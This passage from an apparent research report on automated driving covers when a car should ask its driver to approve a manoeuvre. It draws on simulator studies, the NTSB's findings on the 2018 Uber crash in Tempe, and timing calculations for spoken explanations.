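A system that asks for approval should discard a yes that comes after the deadline and, if the manoeuvre is still possible, ask again. A late no is harder to deal with in a system that acts unless the driver vetoes the manoeuvre. If the car is already halfway into the next lane to pass a lorry, going back may be more dangerous than carrying on, because another car may have closed up behind the lorry. The system should return to its original lane only if that lane is still free, though a driver who disagrees can take the wheel.

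### Decisions in between

If a decision is too urgent for an ordinary exchange but less urgent than an emergency, the designer has several options. One is to have the car ask earlier, for example when a traffic service reports a closed lane 2 km ahead. The car's sensors cannot detect the closure from that far away, so the driver gets the 72 seconds only if the information comes from outside the car. But the driver cannot yet see the closed lane or the traffic beside it. The driver can agree to change lanes at some point, but the car still has to find a safe gap.

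Another option is a veto. It may seem faster than approval, but for an attentive driver it can be slower. Under approval, the car can start as soon as the driver says yes. Under veto, it has to wait until the driver's time to object has run out, unless it also accepts an early yes. In Muslim and colleagues' veto version, that was 6 seconds. The advantage of a veto is that the designer knows in advance when the exchange will end and can calculate how long the driver may have:

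time to object = available time − (detection + preparation + delivery + execution + margin)

For the lorry at 60 km/h, with the values for an ordinary exchange, this gives 9 seconds, which is enough time for the driver to object. For the stationary obstacle at 250 m, it gives 2.3 seconds. An ordinary driver needs 3 seconds to answer, so many would press the button too late. In that case the car might as well just notify the driver, who then at least won't expect it to wait for an answer.

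The car can also gain time by slowing down while it asks. The next table shows how this changes the time available for the stationary obstacle at 120 m. In this simplified comparison, the car begins to slow as soon as the obstacle comes within range.

| Braking while the car waits | Latest moment for hard braking at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 s |
| 2 m/s² | 3.8 s |
| 3 m/s² | 6.1 s |
| 3.3 m/s² | Not needed, because the car stops 3 m short |

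Braking at 2 m/s² adds only 1.5 seconds, but braking at 3 m/s² more than doubles the time. At 3.3 m/s² the car stops before it reaches the obstacle and can wait as long as necessary for permission to drive round. If the obstacle is 250 m away, gentle braking at 2 m/s² is enough, and the car stops after 193 m, or 14 seconds.

The driver does not need to approve this early slowing, because the car can easily undo it. If the obstacle turns out to be a shadow, a second of braking at 2 m/s² will have slowed the car by about 7 km/h. The car can therefore start braking on weaker evidence than it would need for an emergency stop, which saves some of the time needed to confirm the obstacle.

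Slowing down is not always safe. The car behind may be too close, and a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. A car that slows on a slip road while it waits for permission to merge will be going too slowly when it reaches the end. It should ask the driver before it enters the slip road, or merge without asking.

The deadline can also move while the driver is thinking. If the lorry at 250 m brakes at 5 m/s² just as the car detects it, the 34 seconds shrink to 8.8, even with hard braking. That leaves enough time for the ordinary exchange but not for the slow one. When there is too little time left for the driver to answer, the system has to withdraw its question and start braking.

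### Checking again after the driver agrees

A driver's answer can become outdated because the traffic keeps moving after they look. Suppose the car is doing 100 km/h behind the lorry and asks to change lanes. The driver sees another car 80 m back in the next lane and says yes. That car is doing 130 km/h, so it gains 8.3 m every second. Six seconds after the driver looked, it is only 30 m back and would draw level in less than 4 seconds. The driver may have been right to agree, but pulling out now would be dangerous.

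*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several driving questions whose safe answer can change before the reply arrives. For example, a gap that is wide enough for a left turn when the vehicle asks may be too small when the answer arrives, so the right answer changes from "go" to "wait". In the study's design, the vehicle sends these questions to a remote operator, and its planning software checks each answer before acting on it and rejects any that are out of date or physically impossible.

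A car that asks its driver for approval needs the same check. Immediately before it starts the manoeuvre, it has to confirm that the lane is free and that the reason it gave the driver still applies. If either condition fails, the car should return to its safe default, such as following the lorry. It shouldn't switch to a different optional manoeuvre, because the driver hasn't approved one. The car also has to keep checking during the manoeuvre, since another vehicle can enter the same gap from the far side.

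The driver's approval can be useful even if the car has to check everything anyway. Some people would rather stay behind the lorry, and the driver may also notice something that the sensors have missed. Suppose the sensors overlook one vehicle in 1,000 and the driver overlooks one in 20. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one vehicle in 20,000. But a driver who says yes because the car suggested it is not making an independent check, so the risk stays close to one in 1,000.

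### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h. A human operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, published its report in November 2019, including a timeline from the car's data.

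| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian about 107 m ahead, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle and does not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 1.5 s | The classification is "other" again, partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer round her |
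| 1.2 s | The system recognises a bicycle in its path, finds that it can no longer steer round it, and begins to suppress braking |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the steering wheel, with the car at 63 km/h |

The system detected the pedestrian early but took 4.4 seconds to determine that she was in danger. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her previous movement, so it could not identify that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. For the time condition, an object should count as detected only once the system has identified where it is going.

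The plan to steer round her could be carried out for only 0.3 seconds, which is less time than anyone would have needed to read a request to approve it.

Uber deliberately included the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The system delayed braking when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. If braking within those limits could avoid the collision after the delay, the system braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

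The system relied on the operator to notice the danger and act, but it did not alert the operator when the suppression began, and it never requested approval. In one respect this was worse than requesting approval, because an operator who is looking away may still hear a request. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact.

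When the suppression began, the car was already too close to the pedestrian to stop by braking at 7 m/s². Full braking at that moment would still have reduced the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h. Even without the suppression, the car could not have slowed that much, because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 m/s³, and at that rate it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h.

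The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little protection against complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. Other contributing factors included the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB separately found that designing the system not to brake when a crash was unavoidable had made the tests riskier.

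The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre can be reasonable in an experimental system that makes mistakes. It objected that Uber had also removed other protections, such as Volvo's braking and a second operator in the car. One more second seems unlikely to have helped an operator who had no warning, since people are, in the NTSB's words, "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

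After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, let the car brake even when it could only soften an impact, and raised the braking build-up limit to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h. This is some evidence that a car can do without such a delay at low speed, but it doesn't show whether the same is true on faster roads.

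### Asking a remote operator

A driverless vehicle that has stopped somewhere safe can wait minutes for an answer. For example, a fallen branch might block its lane, so that it can get past only by crossing a solid line. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights. It must then propose a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person who need not watch the journey continuously, and send them data for judging the situation.

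The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to assess it and it would not endanger traffic. Without this approval, the vehicle stays where it is. In some cases the supervisor can choose a manoeuvre instead, but the vehicle must refuse it if it would endanger people. The Act requires the vehicle to ask for such instructions with sufficient time in reserve, but does not specify how many seconds.

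Remote approval is much harder when the vehicle is moving. Xie and colleagues designed a display that shows a remote operator how the danger zones grow while an answer is on its way. They tested the idea in a simulator, replacing the operator with a computer rule that refused a manoeuvre if the estimated collision risk was above 30%.

| Delay | Collisions in right turns, ignoring the delay | Collisions in right turns, allowing for it |
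|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 81% | 9% |
| 300 ms | 83% | 34% |
| 400 ms | 97% | 73% |

The benefit also shrank with longer delays in merging and left turns. In a separate analysis of right turns that ignored the delay, a delay of even 100 ms made the rule detect a high risk 0.29 seconds late. Human operators need seconds to answer, so these results are a strong reason for a vehicle to stop before asking them.

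## What happens when drivers are asked to approve a manoeuvre?

The ordinary exchange in the previous section allows the driver 3 seconds to answer. People in driving simulators can answer that quickly, but they often do so without checking what they are agreeing to. They also may not like being asked.

### Being told and being asked

Du and colleagues compared a car that asks permission to act with one that only explains its actions. Their participants, aged 27 on average, each took four drives of 6 to 8 minutes in a simulated level 4 car, which did something unexpected three times per drive. The car explained its actions beforehand on one drive, afterwards on another and not at all on a third. On the remaining drive it explained and then asked permission. Participants rated the car after each drive and, at the end, ranked the four arrangements by how much they trusted them.

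| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust rating | Explaining beforehand scored higher than each of the other three arrangements |
| Trust ranking | Explaining beforehand and asking permission ranked about equally, above the other two |
| Preference (how capable and helpful the car seemed) | Explaining beforehand scored higher than asking permission and than no explanation |
| Perceived intelligence | The car that asked permission seemed less intelligent than the one that explained beforehand |
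| Mental workload and anxiety | No significant differences |

Asking permission therefore did well in the ranking but not in the ratings. Du and colleagues suggest that the two measured different things, because people rated specific qualities such as competence and predictability but decided for themselves what trust meant when ranking. The ranking question also described the four arrangements in words, so some people may have been judging the idea of having a say rather than their experience of it.

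The University of Michigan Robotics Institute's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* reports that the researchers attributed the lower intelligence score to the car seeming unable to decide without human help. But one of the three requests, "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", also revealed a weakness in the car's vision, and no other drive included a message like that. Each arrangement had its own events, with only a little overlap, so the events may explain some of the differences in the table.

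The experiment also measured how people felt about being asked, not how well they decided, which other experiments would have to test. Participants had no duty to watch the road, and none faced an imminent collision. One request was to pull over for an emergency vehicle, which a driver can hardly refuse.

### How quickly people answer

Drivers answer a simple question quickly. In *Cooperative Overtaking*, Walch, Woide and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a simulated automated car that came up behind a slower one on a two-lane country road. The slower car blocked the sensors' view of oncoming traffic, so the automated car asked "Would you like to overtake?" and relied on the driver to check for it. Participants did a memory task on the touchscreen until the question replaced it. They pressed the button after 2.5 seconds on average, and a harder memory task did not slow them down.

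Drivers take much longer to choose between several options, as Walch, Sieber and colleagues found in *Towards Cooperative Driving* (2016). Their 32 participants were watching film trailers when the car detected a broken-down vehicle in its lane. It displayed a warning for 4 seconds, then offered two or three options, such as turning off before the obstacle or handing over control. Participants took 10 to 11 seconds to choose. Because the car had slowed from 80 to 40 km/h, it had 18 seconds from the warning until it would reach the obstacle, which left roughly 3 seconds after a typical answer.

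Some of that delay came from the car reading the question aloud, since one participant reported always waiting for the message to end. Answering by touch was about a second faster than by voice, partly because an experimenter stood in for the speech recognition. Even so, more people preferred speaking (17) than touching the screen (12).

Muslim and colleagues allowed 6 seconds for an answer, which would be ample for someone who needed 2.5 seconds but too short for someone who needed 10.

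### Saying yes too soon

The quick answers in the overtaking experiment were often wrong. Each participant had approved the manoeuvre twelve times, always with no oncoming traffic when they were asked. On the next drive, without warning, a car was approaching at 100 km/h from 246 m away. The participants' own car was doing 70 km/h, so the oncoming car would have passed in about 5 seconds, but only 8 of the 32 participants waited for it.

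Another 4 approved too early but cancelled the manoeuvre themselves. In the other 20 cases, the car had to abandon the overtaking when its sensors detected the oncoming traffic. Seven of those participants then approved too early again, and the car had to abandon the manoeuvre a second time. When participants gave the approvals that the car had to abort, the oncoming car was typically less than 90 m away, and waiting another 2 seconds would have been enough.

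The design of Walch and colleagues' study made mistakes likely. They kept the car only 18 m behind the slower one to restrict the view, and participants complained about this. After twelve uneventful approvals, participants had also learned that it was safe to say yes. One admitted to trying an approval just to see round the car in front. Others may have kept pressing until the car accepted, because they knew the car would prevent a collision.

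One participant trusted the system much more after it had stepped in, and another said that "one clicks too thoughtless on the overtake button". Such reliance on the car is a weakness of any design in which the driver and the car check each other. The car relied on the driver to look for traffic that its sensors could not detect, so if the driver relies on the car to catch mistakes, neither has properly checked the road before the car pulls out.

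Eye tracking showed that before answering, people mostly watched the road ahead and rarely used the mirrors, although a vehicle was following and could have been about to overtake them. When there was oncoming traffic, only 6 of the 27 people with usable recordings looked in the rear-view mirror. An average answer time of 2.5 seconds therefore does not show that drivers can check the road in front and behind in that time.

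Telling drivers that they are responsible does not reliably prevent such mistakes. Walch, Baumann and colleagues (2017), in *Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 18 people play a quiz in a self-driving car that sometimes asked whether to overtake or to pull out at a junction. Before overtaking, the car announced, "If you would like to overtake, you are responsible for the maneuver." Participants approved a manoeuvre at the wrong time in six of 162 situations. The car had no automatic protection against wrong approvals. Two of the six led to head-on collisions. In two others, the car overtook without a clear view and returned to its lane just in time, and participants cancelled the remaining two before anything happened. None of the six mistakes came on a participant's first attempt with a given type of button, which would fit with people becoming careless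 once a method has worked.

People did better in the 2016 experiment with the broken-down vehicle. In 128 of the 384 trials, a road sign made all the car's proposals unlawful, so the driver should have taken over. Participants accepted an unlawful proposal in 19 of these trials (15%). Ten people made this mistake, and three of them said they had misunderstood the sign. Participants accepted a proposal in 238 of the 256 trials where the proposals were lawful. Most were clearly judging the proposals and not just agreeing. However, Walch and colleagues had warned them that some proposals might break traffic rules and that violations would affect their chance of a reward.

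These results allow a rough estimate of how much protection approval adds. Suppose one proposal in 100 is unsafe. If drivers accept 15% of the unsafe proposals and 93% of the safe ones, as in the 2016 experiment, about one in 600 of the manoeuvres the car carries out will be unsafe. If they accept three-quarters of the unsafe ones, as they first did in the overtaking experiment, and all of the safe ones, the figure is about one in 130, only slightly better than the one in 100 expected without asking drivers.

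Drivers on real roads might do worse than the better of these figures. A third of the proposals in the 2016 experiment were unlawful, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. A driver who has accepted 99 sound proposals in a row has much less reason to check the next one.

### Pilots who give their consent

Aviation researchers call approval "management by consent" and have studied it for much longer. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents with instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either an instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse or intervene, but they often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure.

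The pilots were worst at noticing problems with how the automation would carry out an instruction, especially when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A driver who approves a lane change could have the same problem if the car also accelerates to overtake two vehicles when the driver expected it to overtake only one.

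In a dissertation on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) also found that pilots who highly trusted air traffic control missed more conflicts. But pilots who had little trust in the automation also detected conflicts poorly, so making people suspicious of a system does not necessarily make them better at checking it.

In a later review of cockpit automation, Olson writes that people who are short of time use less of the available information, give more weight to whatever seems most important, and settle on one strategy. A driver who is focused on the oncoming lane may forget the car behind, much as participants in the overtaking experiment neglected the rear-view mirror.

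The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how long people can take to notice that automation is doing something they did not intend. The crew had accepted an unexpected change of approach and were short of time. They meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a different beacon, and the aircraft turned almost all the way round among mountains. Olson reports that the crew took nearly a minute to realise this. The aircraft then hit a mountainside. The pilots had given a mistaken command rather than an approval, but like a driver who has just approved a manoeuvre, they had to check that the machine was doing what they intended.

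Airline pilots tend to prefer management by consent, mainly because it keeps them in control. When they are busy or short of time, they lean more towards management by exception (a veto, in this report's terms). Pilots are highly trained and know their aircraft well, so if they overlook conflicts in proposals, drivers with no special training are unlikely to do better, although a lane change is easier to judge than a descent.

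### Advice in a hurry

Experiments outside transport help explain why people agree to bad proposals. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave people logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation.

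In an experiment with 316 people, half had on-screen clocks, including one set to a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Among people who saw the recommendation straight away, those with clocks followed poor advice significantly more often than those without. Swaroop and colleagues think people anchor on the recommendation, adjusting from it but stopping too early when they are short of time.

Under time pressure, people who had to answer before seeing the advice followed poor advice less often than people who did not, but they were slower, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, answering first added about 17 seconds per puzzle. A car could similarly ask "Is the left lane free?" before it mentions overtaking. This should make the driver's judgement more independent, but the extra time makes it suitable only for decisions that can wait.

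The earlier experiment did not find the effect of time pressure. Its participants switched between periods with and without clocks, and once they had worked against the clock, they kept the same pace without it, so Swaroop and colleagues ran the larger experiment. If drivers behave similarly, those whose car often asks urgent questions may start answering every question hastily.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a similar effect in pathology. Under time pressure, a measure of how far 28 participants relied on AI advice rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.54. People with more clinical experience relied on the advice less. Neither experiment involved driving, and a road scene differs from a puzzle because the driver can often see at once that a lane is occupied. The experiments support the idea that time pressure makes people more likely to accept a recommendation, but they cannot show how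 often drivers would do so.

### Buttons, stalks and glances

How a driver approves a manoeuvre can affect whether they look first. In the 2017 experiment, Walch and colleagues compared three kinds of touchscreen approval, each used in 54 situations.

| Method | What the driver did | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Single tap | Pressed a button such as "overtake now" | 4 |
| Countdown | Waited 3.5 to 6 seconds until the button became active | 2 |
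| Confirmation | Chose to plan the manoeuvre, then pressed "lane free" | 0 |

The confirmation method may have worked best because a driver who presses "lane free" is stating that the lane is clear, not just asking to overtake. All six mistakes occurred with the other two methods, but six are too few to be sure, since there would be about a 9% chance of this even if the method made no difference. Most participants found the single tap the most self-explanatory, though they considered the confirmation suitable for overtaking.

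The car can also require the driver to hold a button down until it has reached the other lane. Releasing the button cancels the manoeuvre. In *Click or Hold* (Walch, Mühl and colleagues, 2018), 16 people rated holding the button less usable than pressing it once, with scores of 85 and 92 out of 100. Some participants in the 2019 experiment said holding the button made them feel safer or more involved.

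They also cancelled wrong approvals sooner, typically 0.12 seconds after approving, compared with 2 seconds for those who had to press a cancel button. This comparison is based on only eight cancellations, and 0.12 seconds is faster than people can normally react to something they see. Walch and colleagues had already discarded four other cancellations as probable touchscreen faults. Those came about 0.15 seconds after approval, when there was no oncoming traffic. Some of the cancellations they kept may also have been faults.

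A touchscreen also draws the driver's eyes away from the road. In a simulator study with 29 participants, *Comparison of two human-machineinterfaces for cooperative maneuver-based driving* tested a touch display and a device that recognised gestures. Participants made no input errors on the touch display but looked at it much more often. With gestures, they could keep their eyes on the road but made significantly more errors.

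Drivers of cars now on sale approve manoeuvres in several ways. Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot suggests lane changes on motorways, and drivers originally had to confirm each one with the indicator stalk. A later update let them turn this requirement off. Nissan's ProPILOT 2.0 proposes overtaking a slower vehicle, and the driver agrees by placing their hands on the wheel and pressing a switch. In some recent BMWs, the driver can agree to a proposed lane change by looking at the door mirror.

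Drivers already use the stalk to signal a lane change and can reach it without looking, but neither the stalk nor a switch requires them to check the traffic. Approving with a glance at the mirror makes them look in roughly the right place. However, a driver who knows that a glance starts the manoeuvre may glance just to start it, without taking in the speed of the car behind. A driver could also look at the mirror to decide whether to agree, and the car could treat that look as approval.

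Walch and colleagues suggest using eye tracking differently. The driver would still press a button to approve the manoeuvre, but the car would reject the approval if the driver had not looked at the relevant traffic. Because checking the traffic is separate from approving the manoeuvre, a driver could look in the mirror and then decide against it.

### For and against asking

The best reason to ask a driver is that they may have information the car lacks. Wang, Weisswange and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* that an attentive driver may notice features of a scene that the system does not adequately consider. In the 2016 experiment's example, the sensors detect only a stationary object in the lane, while a person could tell whether it is parked, has broken down or has just been in an accident. The driver may also know that a tractor usually turns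 off at the next farm, so there is no point in overtaking it.

Approval can also keep the driver involved, and many people like it better than taking over. About two-thirds of participants in the overtaking experiment would not have preferred to overtake manually, and participants in the 2017 experiment declined manual driving in 79% of situations. In both cases, though, the alternative was to do the driving themselves. When Du and colleagues compared approval with a car that explains and then acts alone, participants rated approval lower.

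The delay caused by asking is often harmless, since a car behind a slow lorry can wait. Habit is a more serious objection, because a driver who says yes automatically only appears to be checking the decision. It would help if the car asked only when the driver has information it lacks. Each question would then be more likely to deserve attention, and with fewer questions the driver would be less likely to form the habit.

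Drivers who have a real choice about a manoeuvre can reasonably be held responsible for it, and knowing this may encourage them to look carefully. But asking for approval can also shift the blame to a driver who had no real way to judge the manoeuvre. Olson describes a double bind in which pilots are responsible for a system without having the authority to control it. This can happen even when they can physically override the system, because its reasoning may be too complex for them to assess. In one study that Olson cites, pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that did not account for where hazardous weather was heading.

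The drivers who approved overtaking from 18 m behind another car were in a similar situation. They made the final decision, but the car had put them where they could not see well. It would be unfair to hold them fully responsible for what happened next, especially as the same system could have requested approval from further back.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) treats control and responsibility as separate. Participants in a simulator repeatedly overtook on a two-way road and rated, among other things, whether they had sufficient control and whether they felt responsible. In one version, the driver and the automation could both turn the steering wheel at the same time. A driver who disagrees with the automation can then resist the wheel as soon as it begins to move, instead of judging the whole manoeuvre in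 advance and answering yes or no. This only works if the driver's hands are on the wheel and their eyes are on the road, so it would suit a level 2 driver better than someone watching a film.

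## What should the explanation say, and how far ahead?

When a car brakes by itself, it can tell the driver what it is doing, why, or both. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared these messages in a driving simulator. Sixty-four students each drove a 12 km course by hand, and the car braked automatically if debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared. For three of the four groups, the braking and a voice message came about a second apart. Each of these groups heard a different message, and the fourth heard none.

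| Message | What it told the driver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Car is braking" | The action | Drivers ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average |
| "Obstacle ahead" | The reason | Drivers liked this message best |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | Both | Drivers ran over the edge least often, 1.06 times on average, but had the most negative feelings |

The two groups that heard a reason also rated the car higher on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability than the two that did not.

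The safety result is weaker than it looks because it rests on one of six measures. The other five (collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs and driving time) did not differ significantly. Even if the messages had no effect, at least one of six independent measures would show a difference this large about 6% of the time. The figures for drivers' feelings are also confusing, because the group that supposedly felt worst has the higher score on a scale where higher is meant to be better. The paper probably describes the scale incorrectly.

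### Why drivers may dislike the safest message

In this experiment the car controlled only the brakes in an emergency, and the driver still had to steer. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive and neglected the steering. Adding the reason for braking gave them something to look for and steer around.

But the combined message also gave drivers two things to think about at a bad moment, which the researchers believe made them anxious. The study measured anxiety with a questionnaire after the drive, and steering by counting road-edge crossings. Drivers may even have disliked the message partly because it made them deal with the hazard.

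Drivers can also prefer information that doesn't improve their performance. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study in which 39 drivers preferred more information, although it may have slowed their response to hazards. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) tested eight displays online with 225 people. Participants rated the displays more highly than having no information, but did no better on an objective test of situation awareness. A designer who only asks drivers which message they like could therefore choose one that doesn't improve safety, or even reduces it.

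Koo and colleagues recommend telling the driver both the car's action and the reason for it when safety is at stake, and only the reason otherwise. This is awkward because it calls for the longest message when there is the least time. It could work in their simulator because the car braked without waiting for the driver to hear the message or approve the braking.

### What the driver can work out alone

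Some of what a car could explain is already obvious to the driver. Drivers can feel the car braking, which may be one reason the message "Car is braking" was unhelpful by itself.

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) tested how much detail is useful. Its messages were based on the three parts of situation awareness: noticing what is there, understanding it, and predicting what will happen. In one scene, the car stopped abruptly for a pedestrian near a bus. The shortest message was "Running pedestrian detected". A longer version added "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street", and the longest also included "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian".

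The 340 participants watched six short videos online. Some saw the messages as text, some also heard them spoken, and a control group got no explanation.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions about the traffic | Every level of explanation beat no explanation, but the three levels did not differ significantly |
| Trust | The middle level scored highest |
| Mental workload | The middle level scored higher than the shortest level and no explanation |
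| Satisfaction | With text alone, people preferred the two shorter levels; for the longest, they preferred text with voice |

The prediction added little, perhaps because anyone who knows that a running pedestrian wants to cross can already see the danger. Adding a voice slightly improved the participants' answers about traffic, but they had nothing to do but watch, so the extra words were less of a burden to them than they would be to someone driving or reading.

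A display can also let people work out for themselves why the car acts as it does. In the on-road study *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used mixed reality to show passengers what the car had detected, what it was paying attention to, or both. Showing what it had detected improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort, even when the display gave no reason for the car's actions. A passenger who sees a pedestrian highlighted and then feels the car slow down can presumably guess why.

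This kind of display has an advantage in an emergency because it can show the pedestrian before the car has decided to brake, so nobody has to wait for a sentence of explanation. But it only helps people who are looking at it, and these were passengers with no duty to drive.

### How long a message takes

At 150 words a minute, the ordinary speaking rate assumed earlier, each word of an explanation takes 0.4 seconds. A car's voice could be faster, and at 200 words a minute every time in the next table would be a quarter shorter.

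Three of the messages come from the experiments above. The lane-change message comes from *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), in which people riding in a simulated automated car heard spoken explanations.

| Spoken message | Words | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" | 2 | 0.8 s | 22 m |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 7 | 2.8 s | 78 m |
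| "Changing lane to the right because vehicle stopped on my lane" | 11 | 4.4 s | 122 m |
| The longest pedestrian message, with all three parts | 18 | 7.2 s | 200 m |

In the example of a stationary obstacle 120 m ahead, the car must start braking within 2.3 seconds to stop in time. Without braking, it would hit the obstacle after 4.3 seconds. Suppose its computer needs 0.3 seconds before it starts speaking. "Obstacle ahead" then ends after 1.1 seconds, which leaves 1.2 seconds to start braking. The seven-word message ends after 3.1 seconds, when it is too late to stop. If the car had not braked, it would hit the obstacle before an eleven-word message ended.

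In the slow lorry example, the car has 34 seconds before it must slow down, and even the 18-word message would leave about 26 seconds. The driver would lose patience with a longer message well before the car ran out of time to deliver it.

The most useful word should come first, because a driver can start to respond before the message ends. In "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", five words come before "obstacle", so the driver first hears about the obstacle after 2 seconds. "Obstacle ahead, car is braking" starts with the obstacle and gives the same information in two fewer words.

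Understanding and acting on even one word takes longer than hearing it. In *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025), 17 people played a computer game in which a single on-screen word told them which colour of coin to collect. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act on it. Some of that time may have been spent waiting for the right coin to appear, and steering an avatar differs from driving. Still, a designer should not assume that a driver is ready to act as soon as a one-word message ends.

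### From ten seconds to less than one

Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h. The distance at which the car detects the van determines what it can usefully tell the driver. The distances in the next table assume hard braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier examples.

| Available time | Distance to the van | What the car can communicate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
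| 10 s | 333 m | A proposal with a reason | "Van stopped ahead, change lane?" |
| 5 s | 194 m | A short cause | "Van stopped ahead" |
| 2 s | 111 m | A warning with a direction | A tone and a flashing light towards the van |
| Under 1 s | Under 83 m | Nothing useful before it brakes | "Braked for stopped van", afterwards |

Ten seconds is enough time to ask the driver a question. The five words take 2 seconds to say, and the whole dialogue takes 6.9 seconds if the other values are the same as in the ordinary exchange. This works only if the driver is already watching the road, because a driver who has been playing a game may need longer than that just to check the mirror.

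Five seconds is too short for the same dialogue. A very alert driver could press a button in time, but would probably not check the mirror first. The car should start slowing down and say why. If it needs 0.6 seconds to detect the van and prepare the message, "Van stopped ahead" ends after 1.8 seconds. The driver then has 3.2 seconds to look, and can still brake harder or steer.

With only 2 seconds of warning, even a short sentence uses most of the time. A tone or a light takes about half a second and can show where the danger is. Even then, an alert driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond would at best start braking just in time. The car therefore has to brake itself, and the warning mainly prepares the driver for the braking.

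When less than a second is left to act, the car should brake and leave any explanation until it has slowed or stopped and the driver has time to listen.

### Explaining afterwards

People seem to want explanations most when there is least time to give them. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), 18 people watched 38 short driving clips and rated how necessary an explanation was for each, from 1 to 10. The average rating for a clip ranged from 2.27 to 8.22. Participants' ratings agreed most for a clip with sudden braking and least for one in which a car gradually sped up.

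A near-crash raised the ratings more than any other feature the researchers tested, but the correlation was only 0.18, so near-crashes accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. Merging, slowing down and parking had weaker effects, and pedestrians and stop signs had almost none. People disagreed a lot, and those the researchers classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did. A rule such as "always explain near-crashes" is reasonable, but it would not account for most of the differences between people.

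In a near-crash, the explanation usually has to come afterward. Körber and colleagues (2018), cited by Avetisyan and colleagues, tested giving drivers the reason for a takeover request after the event. Forty people went through three takeovers in a simulator, and half of them received explanations, which came 14 seconds after the request according to Bairy and colleagues. The drivers who received explanations were more confident that they knew how the system worked and why it had handed over control, but the explanations did not increase their trust or acceptance.

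Du and colleagues also found that people trusted a car more if it explained itself before acting. In an emergency stop the car cannot explain itself first, but an explanation afterwards at least lets the driver know whether it braked for a real obstacle.

A later explanation can also be more detailed. *NARRATE* (2026), a collection of Australian drivers' explanations of their own driving, includes comments made in the car and reflections recorded later with the help of video. The comments capture what stood out while drivers were busy, and the later reflections let them elaborate. Designers could similarly have the car give a brief explanation at the time and a fuller one on request once it is parked.

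### Too early or too often

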